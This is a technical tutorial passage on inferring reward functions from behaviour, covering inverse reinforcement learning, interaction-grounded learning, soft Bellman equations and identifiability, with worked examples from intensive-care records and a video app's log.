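# Inferring a reward function from actions, context and feedback

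## The task, the data and the terms

Reward inference is the problem of working out, from a record of actions, what made some outcomes better than others. In machine learning, the answer is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions over time, usually works in the opposite direction, starting from a reward function and looking for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal behaviour can recover the costs behind it. Economists took it up in the 1970s to estimate what people value from their choices, and machine-learning researchers did so around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement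 learning. Interaction-grounded learning, a version that dates from 2021, starts from a system's own actions and the reactions they drew.

Medical records are an example of the data used in the older version of the task. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with acutely low blood pressure at a Boston hospital. Each hour of the record includes fourteen clinical measurements and one of four treatments: nothing, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a rapid infusion of fluid, or both the drug and the fluid. The data cover about 100,000 treatment decisions but don't include the aim of any of them. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the kind of answer one might hope to infer, which is that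 clinicians care about both raising blood pressure and keeping fluid out of the lungs.

A recommender's log illustrates the newer version of the task. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) released data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. For about two weeks, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. It did this 1,186,059 times to 27,285 people, an average of about 43 times each, and logged twelve signals of how they reacted, including clicks, likes, "hate" marks and viewing time. None of these signals directly measures what one would like to know, whether the person was glad to have seen the video. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) cite research on online news in which, 15% of the time, readers clicked on articles they strongly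 disliked.

The same terms describe both records. The context, $x$, is what the chooser knows before acting, here the patient's readings or the user's profile. The action, $a$, is the option chosen from the $K$ available. Feedback, $y$, is the reaction that follows, which is not labeled as good or bad. The latent reward, $r$, is the unobserved value of the outcome, and $R(x,a)$ is its expected value for action $a$ in context $x$. An actor is a person or system whose actions we observe and assume to serve a reward. In the hospital, the actor is the clinician.

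### Bandits and decision processes

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit. A context arrives, the chooser picks an action, and a reward follows, but none of this affects the next context. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a system that places an advertisement on a web page. The choice of advertisement affects whether the reader clicks, but not which page another reader opens next. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) treats the allocation of donor livers as a contextual bandit because which organs arrive tomorrow hardly depends on who received one today.

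In intensive care, by contrast, fluid given at three o'clock changes the blood pressure at four, and so changes the decision the doctor then faces. This case can be described by a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (called contexts above), a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Text generation by a language model is also a Markov decision process, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text, which leaves the reward as the only unknown.

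A policy, written $\pi(a\mid x)$, gives the probability of each action in each context. "At a mean pressure below 60, vasopressor nine times in ten, fluid otherwise" is a piece of one. The value function tells how much reward a policy can expect to collect from a given starting point:

$$V_\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(x_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;x_0=x\Big].$$

The value of a policy $\pi$ for a patient who arrives with a pressure of 58 is the average total of all later rewards if the staff keep treating according to $\pi$. A bandit has no later rewards to add up, so the value of a policy is the average of $R(x,a)$ over the contexts that occur and the actions the policy picks.

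The discount factor $\gamma$ in the sum is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. At $\gamma=0$, only the reward at the present step counts. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth $0.99^{15}=0.86$ at the start, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84.

The reward inferred from an action depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose a doctor gives fluid that helps the patient's blood pressure this hour but burdens the lungs tomorrow. If $\gamma$ is low, the doctor may still care greatly about the lungs, since tomorrow hardly counts, whereas a high $\gamma$ suggests that the doctor puts blood pressure first. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) takes the discount factor as known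 because choices do not reveal it without further assumptions or other sources of information.

Regret is the reward a chooser misses by not following the best available policy. Over $T$ rounds of a bandit,

$$\text{Regret}(T)=T\,V(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(x_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If that policy would have pleased 300 of 1,000 users and the recommender pleased 220, its regret is 80. Classical inverse reinforcement learning in effect assumes that the actor's regret is close to zero. Interaction-grounded learning tries to make the system's own regret small, with an awkward twist: regret counts latent reward, so nobody can compute it from the log. Theorists bound it under stated assumptions, and experimenters measure it in simulations where they have hidden the reward themselves.

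### Where the evidence lies

In the hospital, the doctor's action is the evidence about the reward. The doctor knew something about what would help and was trying to achieve it, so giving a vasopressor at a blood pressure of 55 suggests that it served the doctor's aims better than the alternatives did. Inferring the reward requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how the actor's reward produces the actor's policy. The usual model assumes that the actor chooses better actions more often, though not always. We can't infer anything about rewards from the choices unless we assume that the actor was pursuing something.

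For the random insertions in KuaiRand, the app drew videos at random, with the same chance for each, so how often a video appears carries no information about what anyone liked. Inverse reinforcement learning that treated the app as a skilled actor would turn these equal frequencies into equal rewards, making all 7,583 videos worth the same to every user.

The evidence about the reward is in how the feedback changes with the action. Suppose an app shows a user one of ten videos at random, and the user replays the third video 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A replay then raises the chance that the video was the third from 10% to 64%. If the user pauses all ten videos equally often, a pause leaves that chance at 10%. Unlike pauses, replays therefore depend on something that differs between videos. Maghakian and colleagues use this contrast by training an action decoder,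 a model that predicts the action from the context and the feedback that followed. They assume that for any one user the action can affect the feedback only through the reward, so feedback that helps to predict the action must contain information about the reward.

In both the viewing-time and hospital examples, the assumption that turns data into a reward comes from outside the data, and it can fail. A ten-minute video can collect more viewing time than a ten-second one whatever the viewer thinks of it, so a long viewing time would help to identify the video without showing whether the viewer was satisfied. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) challenges the hospital's version, arguing that clinicians often fall short of near-optimal treatment because expertise, hospital protocols and patients all vary.

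Running the action decoder on the hospital's record would not work either. If every patient below a certain blood pressure receives a vasopressor, the context already reveals the action, and the next reading adds no information about it. The record also doesn't show how the patient would have reacted to a different action. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) obtains these comparisons by having the system choose actions at random part of the time, but a hospital cannot do that with patients in shock.

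### Before and after the action

The same kind of signal can be context or feedback, depending only on whether it arrives before or after the action. Xie and colleagues illustrate their setting with a computer that reads a person's brain signals through electrodes. The person thinks of the number 5, and the computer records this signal, which is the context. The computer responds by showing a 7, and the same electrodes record the person's reaction, which is the feedback.

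In a process with many steps, the same measurement can be feedback on one action and context for the next. Blood pressure at four o'clock is feedback on the treatment at three and part of the context for the treatment at four. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) list follow-up questions among the signals from which a chatbot might learn whether a user is satisfied. A follow-up question also has both roles, since it is feedback on the last answer and the next answer has to address it. The paper's model avoids this overlap by placing the feedback after the last step of the interaction.

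Mistakes about timing bias the result in predictable ways. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so if an analyst pairs each dose with the reading taken an hour later, doctors will seem to give them to patients whose pressure is fine, and the inferred reward will be fitted to that false pattern. An action decoder can be misled by a signal that came before the action. If a recommender picks videos by the user's last search, and the analyst files the search under feedback, the decoder will predict the video very well from the search because it has learned the recommender's rule, which has nothing to do with the user's satisfaction.

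Leaving out something the actor saw is as harmful as misplacing it. In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors correctly give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If blood pressure is missing from the record, conventional inverse reinforcement learning may assign B the higher reward and classify a quarter of the decisions as poor. The effect also appears in the intensive-care data, where the standard method reproduced 63% of the clinicians' actions with all recorded measurements as context and 55% with only the time step. Even the full set of measurements leaves out what a doctor notices at the bedside.

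The actor's context also includes past feedback, even from other patients. In the model of Hüyük and colleagues, a clinician who allocates livers forms a belief about which features of the patient and organ matter, acts on it, sees the result and revises the belief. The clinician can therefore make different decisions in two identical cases some years apart while pursuing the same aim. An analyst who assumes one fixed policy would have to attribute the difference to noise or a change in goals.

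### Choosing a procedure

Comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and says which is better, are a third kind of data that has become common with language models. They can be used to train a reward model, which scores outputs. A person can judge outputs without being able to produce a good one, which is why *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses comparisons between courses of treatment where the treatments themselves are an unreliable guide.

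| What the record contains | Example | Where the evidence lies | Main assumption | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled actor's choices and the contexts the actor saw | Treatments in intensive care | Which action the actor chose | The actor tends to choose what serves the reward | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Actions and the reactions to them, without reward labels | Random videos, with clicks and viewing times | How reactions change with the action | The action affects the reaction only through the reward | Interaction-grounded learning, for instance with an action decoder |
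| Comparisons between outputs | Two answers to a question and a rater's verdict | Which output the rater prefers | Better outputs win more often | A reward model |

Some records fit more than one row. One of Kuaishou's screens shows thumbnails in two columns, and users tap the video they want to watch. The tap is feedback if we treat the app as the chooser. If we treat the user as the chooser, the tap is an action, the thumbnails are the context, and inverse reinforcement learning applies. This second reading needs no random insertions, but it assumes that people tap what is good for them. The news readers who clicked on articles they disliked are a reason to doubt that assumption.

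### What the answer is for

How precisely one needs to know the reward depends on its use. Imitation requires the least precision. A hospital that wants software to treat patients as its staff do can train a model to predict the staff's actions from the context, without inferring a reward. If it does infer one, any reward that leads to the same policy will work, and many such rewards always exist.

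Rewards that predict the same behaviour in one setting can predict different behaviour when the setting changes, for example if the hospital runs out of vasopressors or a new drug acts twice as long. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting, which is that people adapt their decisions when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to past decisions may no longer hold. They argue that a valid forecast may require the specific reward that the actor faces. Van der Laan and colleagues show, however, that under their behavioural model one can estimate how much better one policy is than another for the actor without settling on a single reward, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour give the same difference. Stating the reward itself as a number requires a further convention, such as setting the reward of "no treatment" to zero in every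 state.

An audit aims to examine the reward itself. Hüyük and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a new guideline tells clinicians to weigh two features they used to neglect. The inferred reward shows that only one gained importance, so the authorities revise the guideline. Bovenzi and colleagues audit individual decisions. They infer one reward from the treatment of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and another from the treatment of 6,224 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They then score each patient's course of treatment by how far the chosen actions fell short of the best ones under the relevant reward, set aside the worst-scoring courses and infer the reward again from the rest.

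The scores measure clinicians against the consensus of their peers, so a doctor who departs from common practice for a good reason scores as badly as one who makes a mistake. A doctor who acted on something missing from the record may also score badly. Scoring also has a problem that imitation does not, because two reward functions can imply the same treatment for every patient but give different measures of how bad a given departure was. The score's reliability therefore depends on the grounds for choosing one reward function over the other.

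## From action frequencies to a reward

Getting from a record of choices to a reward takes four steps. The analyst estimates the policy from how often the actor takes each action in each context, picks a behavioural model, runs that model backwards to find the reward, and checks the result on contexts left out of the estimate. The usual behavioural model is the softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

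$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp(R(x,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{b}\exp(R(x,b)/\lambda)}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how randomly the actor chooses. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the actor takes it 2.7 times as often at $\lambda=1$ and about 22,000 times as often at $\lambda=0.1$.

### A single choice

The simplest case is the contextual bandit. Suppose Kuaishou's two-column screen repeatedly offers one user a cooking video, a football clip and a news item, and we treat the user as the actor. The user taps cooking 70% of the time, football 20% and news 10%. These frequencies are the estimated policy. Cao and colleagues note that they converge on the true policy as the record grows, provided that every context keeps coming up.

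To invert the softmax rule, take logarithms of both sides:

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid x)=R(x,a)-\lambda\log\sum_b\exp(R(x,b)/\lambda).$$

The last term sums over all the actions, so it is the same whichever action $a$ we ask about. Calling it $c(x)$ gives

$$R(x,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid x)+c(x).$$

Subtracting one action's reward from another's cancels the constant and leaves $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. At $\lambda=1$, cooking's reward exceeds football's by $\log(0.7/0.2)=1.25$ and news's by $\log(0.7/0.1)=1.95$. At $\lambda=0.5$, both gaps halve, to 0.63 and 0.97.

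The taps don't determine $\lambda$, because a careful user with a slight preference and a careless user with a strong one can produce the same tap frequencies. Analysts therefore often set $\lambda=1$ and measure rewards in units of the temperature. The taps don't determine $c(x)$ either, because a screen of videos the user loves could produce the same frequencies as a screen of videos they barely tolerate.

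Sampling error is a more ordinary problem. If the user tapped two actions $n_a$ and $n_b$ times, the standard error of the gap between them is about $\lambda\sqrt{1/n_a+1/n_b}$. Ten taps, seven on cooking and two on football, give a standard error of 0.80 on a gap of 1.25. The 95% range then runs from roughly −0.3 to 2.8, so we can't be confident that the user prefers cooking. With 1,000 taps in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.08 and the range narrows to between 1.1 and 1.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rarer action, so it is hard to estimate how bad a rarely chosen option is.

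An action the actor never chose is even worse, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Yet a user who taps news 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of not tapping it in ten tries. A common fix is to add a small count to every action, but the analyst's choice of count then in effect determines the answer. If the user tapped cooking seven times, football three times and news never, adding half a tap to each puts news 2.7 behind cooking, while adding a tenth of a tap puts it 4.3 behind. If the record is long enough, a zero does support an estimate of the minimum gap. No news taps in 1,000 would put the true share below about 0.3%, which places news at least roughly 5.5 behind an action with a 70% share.

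Real contexts seldom recur exactly, so analysts usually can't rely on counting alone. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(x,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi$ lists measurable properties of the context and action, such as a video's length, and $\theta$ holds their weights. They then use maximum-likelihood estimation to find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the weights are the same in every context, a tap on one screen helps to estimate the reward on another.

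Shared features also make the check on held-out contexts informative, because weights learned on some screens can fail on others. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the trivial estimate $R(x,a)=\log\pi(a\mid x)$ always fits the observed behaviour perfectly, so with a separate reward for each context and action, a good fit shows only that the counts were accurate. One score for the held-out test is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actions the user took. For the user above, a perfect model scores 0.45 and uniform guessing scores 0.33. The softmax rule also predicts that if the app removes the news item from the screen, the ratio of cooking taps to football taps should stay at 3.5 to 1.

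### Choices with later consequences

A doctor who gives a drug for the sake of the next hour's blood pressure isn't choosing by the immediate reward alone. The softmax rule then applies to $Q(x,a)$, the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q(x,a)=R(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a)\,V(x'),$$

$$V(x)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp(Q(x,a)/\lambda),\qquad \pi(a\mid x)=\exp\!\big((Q(x,a)-V(x))/\lambda\big).$$

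Here $p(x'\mid x,a)$ is the probability that $x'$ is the next context. The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equation, $V(x)$ is the largest of the $Q$ values, while the soft version blends them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that with $K$ actions the blend exceeds the largest $Q$ by at most $\lambda\log K$. One can solve the equations by working backwards from the last step if there is one, and otherwise by starting from any guess and applying them repeatedly. Each repeated pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ it can take about 460 passes to cut the error to 1% of its initial size.

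In a toy record, patients arrive with low blood pressure and stay for two hours before a transfer. Each hour, the staff either give a dose of a drug or wait. A dose in the first hour makes the pressure normal in the second, but a dose in the second hour comes too late to help. The staff give a dose to 80% of patients in the first hour and 10% in the second, regardless of blood pressure. Let the reward be $\theta_1$ for each hour of normal pressure plus $\theta_2$ for each dose, with $\lambda=\gamma=1$. The average patient in the record has 0.8 hours of normal pressure and 0.9 doses.

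The maximum-causal-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, looks for the most random policy that reproduces these feature totals. The idea is to assume no more about the actor than the record requires. Each total acts as a constraint on the policy, and the reward weights emerge from the optimisation as the strength with which each constraint has to pull. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for linear features this gives the same answer as maximum likelihood with the soft Bellman policy. In a large record, and with later choices discounted by $\gamma$, the log-likelihood reduces to the reward that the recorded behaviour collects minus the soft value of the starting context, up to a constant:

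$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\text{record}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_\theta(x_t,a_t)\Big]-V_\theta(x_0)+\text{constant}.$$

Raising a feature's weight increases the first term in proportion to how much of the feature the record contains. It increases the second in proportion to how much of it the model's own policy would collect. The gradient is therefore the observed feature totals minus the expected ones:

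$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{record}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(x_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(x_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each update solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forward to get its expected totals, and moves the weights along the gradient. In the toy record, weights of zero give a policy under which the staff dose half the patients each hour. The expected totals are then 0.5 normal hours and 1.0 doses, so the gradient is $(0.8-0.5,\;0.9-1.0)=(0.3,\,-0.1)$. A step of size 1 makes these numbers the new weights.

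| | Weight on a normal hour | Weight on a dose | Normal hours per patient | Doses per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| After one step | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| At the maximum | 3.58 | −2.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Record | | | 0.80 | 0.90 |

After the first step, doses carry a negative weight, but the expected number of doses still rises slightly because normal pressure now carries a positive weight and a first-hour dose produces it. The next gradient is about $(0.25,\,-0.12)$, and further steps continue in the same direction until the totals match.

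If we applied the one-step formula to the first hour, we would conclude that the staff like giving the drug, since the reward for a dose exceeds that for waiting by $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. The sequential model implies that a dose has a reward of $-2.20$ and that the hour of normal pressure it produces has a value of 3.58. Together they give a dose the same net advantage of 1.39 over waiting.

The same gradient works for a neural-network reward if we replace $\phi$ with the derivative of the reward with respect to the network's parameters. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) derives this general form. The maximum-entropy argument no longer applies to such a reward, but Gleave and Toyer find that the method still appears to work well in practice.

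### Feedback the actor has already seen

The policy estimate must account for any feedback the actor had already seen. Suppose a doctor gives fluid and looks at the next pressure reading. If the pressure rose, the doctor gives fluid again 90% of the time, and if it didn't, the doctor switches to a vasopressor 90% of the time. If the pressure rises in half of all patients, the doctor chooses fluid and vasopressor equally often overall, and an analyst who left out the reading would conclude that the doctor was indifferent. When the context includes the reading, the log-odds of choosing fluid over vasopressor are 2.20 after a rise and −2.20 otherwise.

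Causal entropy measures the randomness of each action given only what the actor knows when taking it, whereas the ordinary conditional entropy of the actions, as Gleave and Toyer explain, also conditions on later states. The policy in the inversion formula must likewise condition only on what the actor knows at the time. An action decoder also uses later feedback, so the logarithms of its probabilities aren't rewards in the sense used here.

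If the context includes every past reaction, the number of possible histories grows very quickly. With four treatments and a response that is either up or down, each hour has eight possible outcomes, so five hours have 32,768 possible histories. Spread evenly, the roughly 100,000 decisions in the intensive-care record would leave about three per history, far too few to estimate action frequencies by counting. Features can summarise the history instead, for example by recording how often each treatment has worked on this patient.

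If the actor is still learning, like the clinicians who allocate livers, a full model must also include the actor's changing beliefs in the state, as Rawat and Rust note. The value of an action then includes what the actor will learn from its outcome. A doctor may try an unfamiliar drug partly to see whether it works, and if the model leaves out beliefs, we would mistake that motive for a liking for the drug.

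### What the methods choose differently

Many rewards fit any given behaviour, so each method needs a rule for choosing one. Each also has to deal with the computation needed to solve a planning problem every time it tries a new reward.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the actor always takes the best action. They described all the rewards for which the observed policy is optimal, then chose one by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here the quantity is how much better the actor's action is than the alternatives, summed over the states. Doubling a reward doubles this margin, so the programme has to cap the reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a penalty on the reward's size, for analysts who want it to be zero in most states. The method needs one best action per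 context, so it doesn't use frequencies such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the 30% of taps on other options contradict its assumption.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to match the expert's performance without having to find the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Their algorithm finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops after a small number of rounds with performance close to the expert's, but it may not recover the expert's reward, so it is suitable for imitating the expert but not for auditing that reward.

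Both methods require a single reward under which the actor's behaviour is clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart and colleagues objected that real behaviour is noisy and that the chosen features always leave out something the actor cared about. Probabilistic methods allow for both problems.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian method (2007) begins with a prior distribution over rewards, scores each reward by how probable it makes the recorded choices, and returns a distribution over rewards instead of a single one. An analyst with records from twenty patients can then see how much uncertainty remains. The method requires a lot of computation, and Gleave and Toyer report that researchers have demonstrated it only in fairly simple settings. It also uses the softmax rule with ordinary $Q$ values, as if the actor expected to choose perfectly from the next step on, which affects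 the predicted probabilities when options branch. Suppose one turn leads to a single route and another leads to a fork with two more, and all three routes are equally good. Under the Bayesian model, the actor is equally likely to take either turn, so the single route gets a probability of 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The soft Bellman equations give each route 1/3, because the soft value of the fork is higher by $\log 2$.

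Ziebart's earlier version of maximum entropy, from 2008, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, in proportion to the exponential of their total reward. It matches the causal version when each action has only one possible outcome, but when outcomes are uncertain, it treats good luck as something an actor can choose. For example, suppose an actor can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, and at $\lambda=1$ the actor takes it 38% of the time in the causal version but 85% of the time in the trajectory version. An analyst who used the trajectory version on people who mostly decline such gambles would underestimate how much they value the prize. According to Rawat and Rust, the trajectory version correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes in Ziebart's study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It may have done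 well there because road networks are close to deterministic.

Adversarial methods tackle the size of the planning problem. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2016, estimates the expected feature totals from sampled trajectories, reweights the samples to correct for the policy that produced them, and improves the policy only a little between reward updates. Justin Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2018) trains a classifier to tell the actor's steps from those of a learning policy, while the policy learns to fool it. The classifier's score for a step from $x$ to $x'$ has a fixed form,

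$$f(x,x')=g(x)+\gamma h(x')-h(x),$$

in which $g$ is meant to hold the reward and $h$ the value of being in a state. The classifier gives the step a probability of $e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi(a\mid x))$ of being the actor's.

Kang shows that once the policy matches the actor, the classifier can do no better than even odds everywhere, which forces $f$ to equal $\log\pi(a\mid x)$. An analyst gets the same quantity by counting actions. Splitting $f$ correctly into reward and value takes further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that transitions are deterministic. Where these roughly hold, the split can be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu's team disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy from a related method that only imitates failed completely, while the reward from AIRL let the robot learn a new, crawling gait.

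IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues published in 2021, needs neither adversarial training nor an inner planning loop. It fits $Q$ directly and uses the soft Bellman equation to calculate the reward as $Q(x,a)$ minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Any $Q$ gives some reward that satisfies the equation. Kang shows that the part of the objective that fits behaviour has the same value for the many rewards that explain it. The choice among them therefore depends on a penalty on the reward's size, which is not evidence of what the actor wanted.

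### The same model in economics

Economists had reached the soft Bellman equations earlier, through dynamic discrete choice. John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, used such a model in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces its engines. The actor always takes the best action, but part of the reward is a private shock that the analyst can't see. The shock is different for each action and each date. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, averaging over it yields exactly the softmax rule. The temperature is the spread of the shocks. Van der Laan and colleagues note that with a discount factor of zero, the model reduces to the multinomial logit that economists use for one-off choices. The example of the three thumbnails is one of these choices.

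In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the actor earns a bonus for choosing randomly. Kang proves that with matching units the two models give the same $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution of records, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) sets out the same equivalence. The models therefore can't be distinguished using this kind of data, however much of it there is. Rawat and Rust find the economists' version easier to believe, since it isn't clear why people would care about the randomness of their own policy. The choice of model affects how an auditor interprets a doctor's departure from the usual treatment, which is a response to something real that the record lacks in the economists' model but just noise in the maximum-entropy one.

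Rust's estimation procedure, the nested fixed point, tries a set of weights, solves the soft Bellman equations, computes the likelihood and adjusts the weights. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the equations again for every trial reward. The observed frequencies already show how the actor will behave later, so the analyst can use them to calculate future values once. If the analyst also fixes the reward of one action in every state, the whole reward table follows from the frequencies and the transition probabilities.

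Fixing that action's reward can make the inferred reward misleading. Suppose the analyst sets the reward for waiting to zero in both hours of the toy record, whatever the pressure. A dose is then worth +1.39 in the first hour and −2.20 in the second. The first figure is higher because it has to include the benefit of the normal pressure that dose produced. This reward and the earlier one, which gave 3.58 for a normal hour and −2.20 for any dose, predict the staff's behaviour equally well.

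### Matching the method to the record

Sun and van der Schaar sort the methods by whether the analyst can run new policies in the environment or a simulator, or has only a fixed log. A robotics team can usually run new policies, while a hospital usually has only the log. AIRL needs fresh samples from its current policy at every update, so it is a poor fit for medical records even if it performs well on simulated robots.

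| Method | How it settles on a reward | Records it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | Largest lead for the actor's action, within a bound | A small problem with known transitions and a nearly perfect actor |
| Feature matching | Any weights that lead to the same feature totals | Demonstrations plus a simulator, when imitation is the aim |
| Bayesian | Keeps a distribution over rewards | Few demonstrations and few states |
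| Maximum causal entropy | Highest likelihood under the soft Bellman policy | Noisy choices, such as routes, with transitions that one can list or estimate |
| Guided cost learning, AIRL | A learned reward, trained on samples | Robots and other continuous problems with a simulator |
| IQ-Learn | A penalty on the reward's size | Logs or simulators, when the policy matters more than the reward |
| Nested fixed point | Highest likelihood under a stated reward formula | Small tables where precise estimates matter |
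| Hotz–Miller | A stated reward formula, or one action's reward fixed in advance | Many repeated choices per state |

Logs with many continuous variables and no simulator are the hardest case. Kang's 2026 comparison finds a weakness in each of the older options. The nested fixed point uses the data efficiently, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Hotz–Miller shortcut takes little computation but requires an estimate of the transition probabilities, which also deteriorates as variables are added. Newer variants avoid that estimate by using the recorded transitions directly, but the simplest of them can be unstable. Kang gives an example with two states and no rewards in which the estimated values grow without limit.

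Kang co-authored *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, which proposes a method called GLADIUS for such logs. It fits $Q$ with one neural network and the expected next value with another. The second network is needed because each recorded step shows only one of the possible next states, and an estimator that treats this outcome as the average will mistake chance variation for error in $Q$. GLADIUS still needs one action with a known reward in every state, and its convergence guarantee assumes that the networks can represent the true functions. Kang compares the methods' assumptions and guarantees, so the comparison doesn't show which would do best on a given hospital's data. Rawat and Rust also report that a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray avoids the inner loop and runs up to a thousand times faster.

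More elaborate methods don't always improve on simple ones. Kang cites a 2022 study of an adversarial method adapted to fixed logs. The method's apparent advantage over behaviour cloning, which just predicts the action from the context, came entirely from differences in network design and regularisation. Behaviour cloning is therefore the baseline to run first. If an inferred reward predicts held-out choices no better than behaviour cloning does, it needs another justification, such as its predictions for a changed setting.

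Rawat and Rust describe two results that show the difference. The largest published application they know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips with a 360-million-parameter model, and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. This is strong evidence that the model predicts well in a familiar setting. In a 2006 study, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted their model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. The control group's action frequencies alone could not have supplied that prediction.

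## What behaviour cannot settle and which extra observations help

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much of a reward function the action frequencies leave undetermined. They assume the analyst knows the correct behavioural model, the exact policy, the transition probabilities, the temperature and the discount factor, so the remaining ambiguity cannot come from limited data or a wrong model.

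### One free number per state

Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that exactly one reward makes this policy the softmax actor's best choice and $v$ its value function:

$$R(x,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid x)+v(x)-\gamma\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a)\,v(x').$$

The formula follows from the soft Bellman equations. They give $Q(x,a)=V(x)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid x)$, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q$ leaves the reward. We can choose any function $v$ for $V$, and it will be the value function of the resulting reward, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. When the discount factor is 0, the formula reduces to the one-step inversion, with $v(x)$ in place of the constant $c(x)$.

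A counting argument gives the same result. With $n$ states and $K$ actions, an analyst must find $nK$ rewards. The policy supplies only $n(K-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state. With 1,000 patient states and four treatments, the analyst has 3,000 equations for 4,000 rewards, and a longer record makes those equations more precise but doesn't add any. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, so finer measurements don't help either.

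Suppose an actor moves between two states, and at each step either stays or switches. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The actor switches from state 1 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.8. Here are two of the rewards that fit:

- Reward A sets $v=0$ in both states. Each reward is then the logarithm of a probability, so switching from state 1 earns −0.22 and staying there earns −1.61.
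- Reward B sets $v=10$ in state 2 only. Switching from state 1 now earns $-0.22-0.9\times10=-9.22$, and staying there still earns −1.61.

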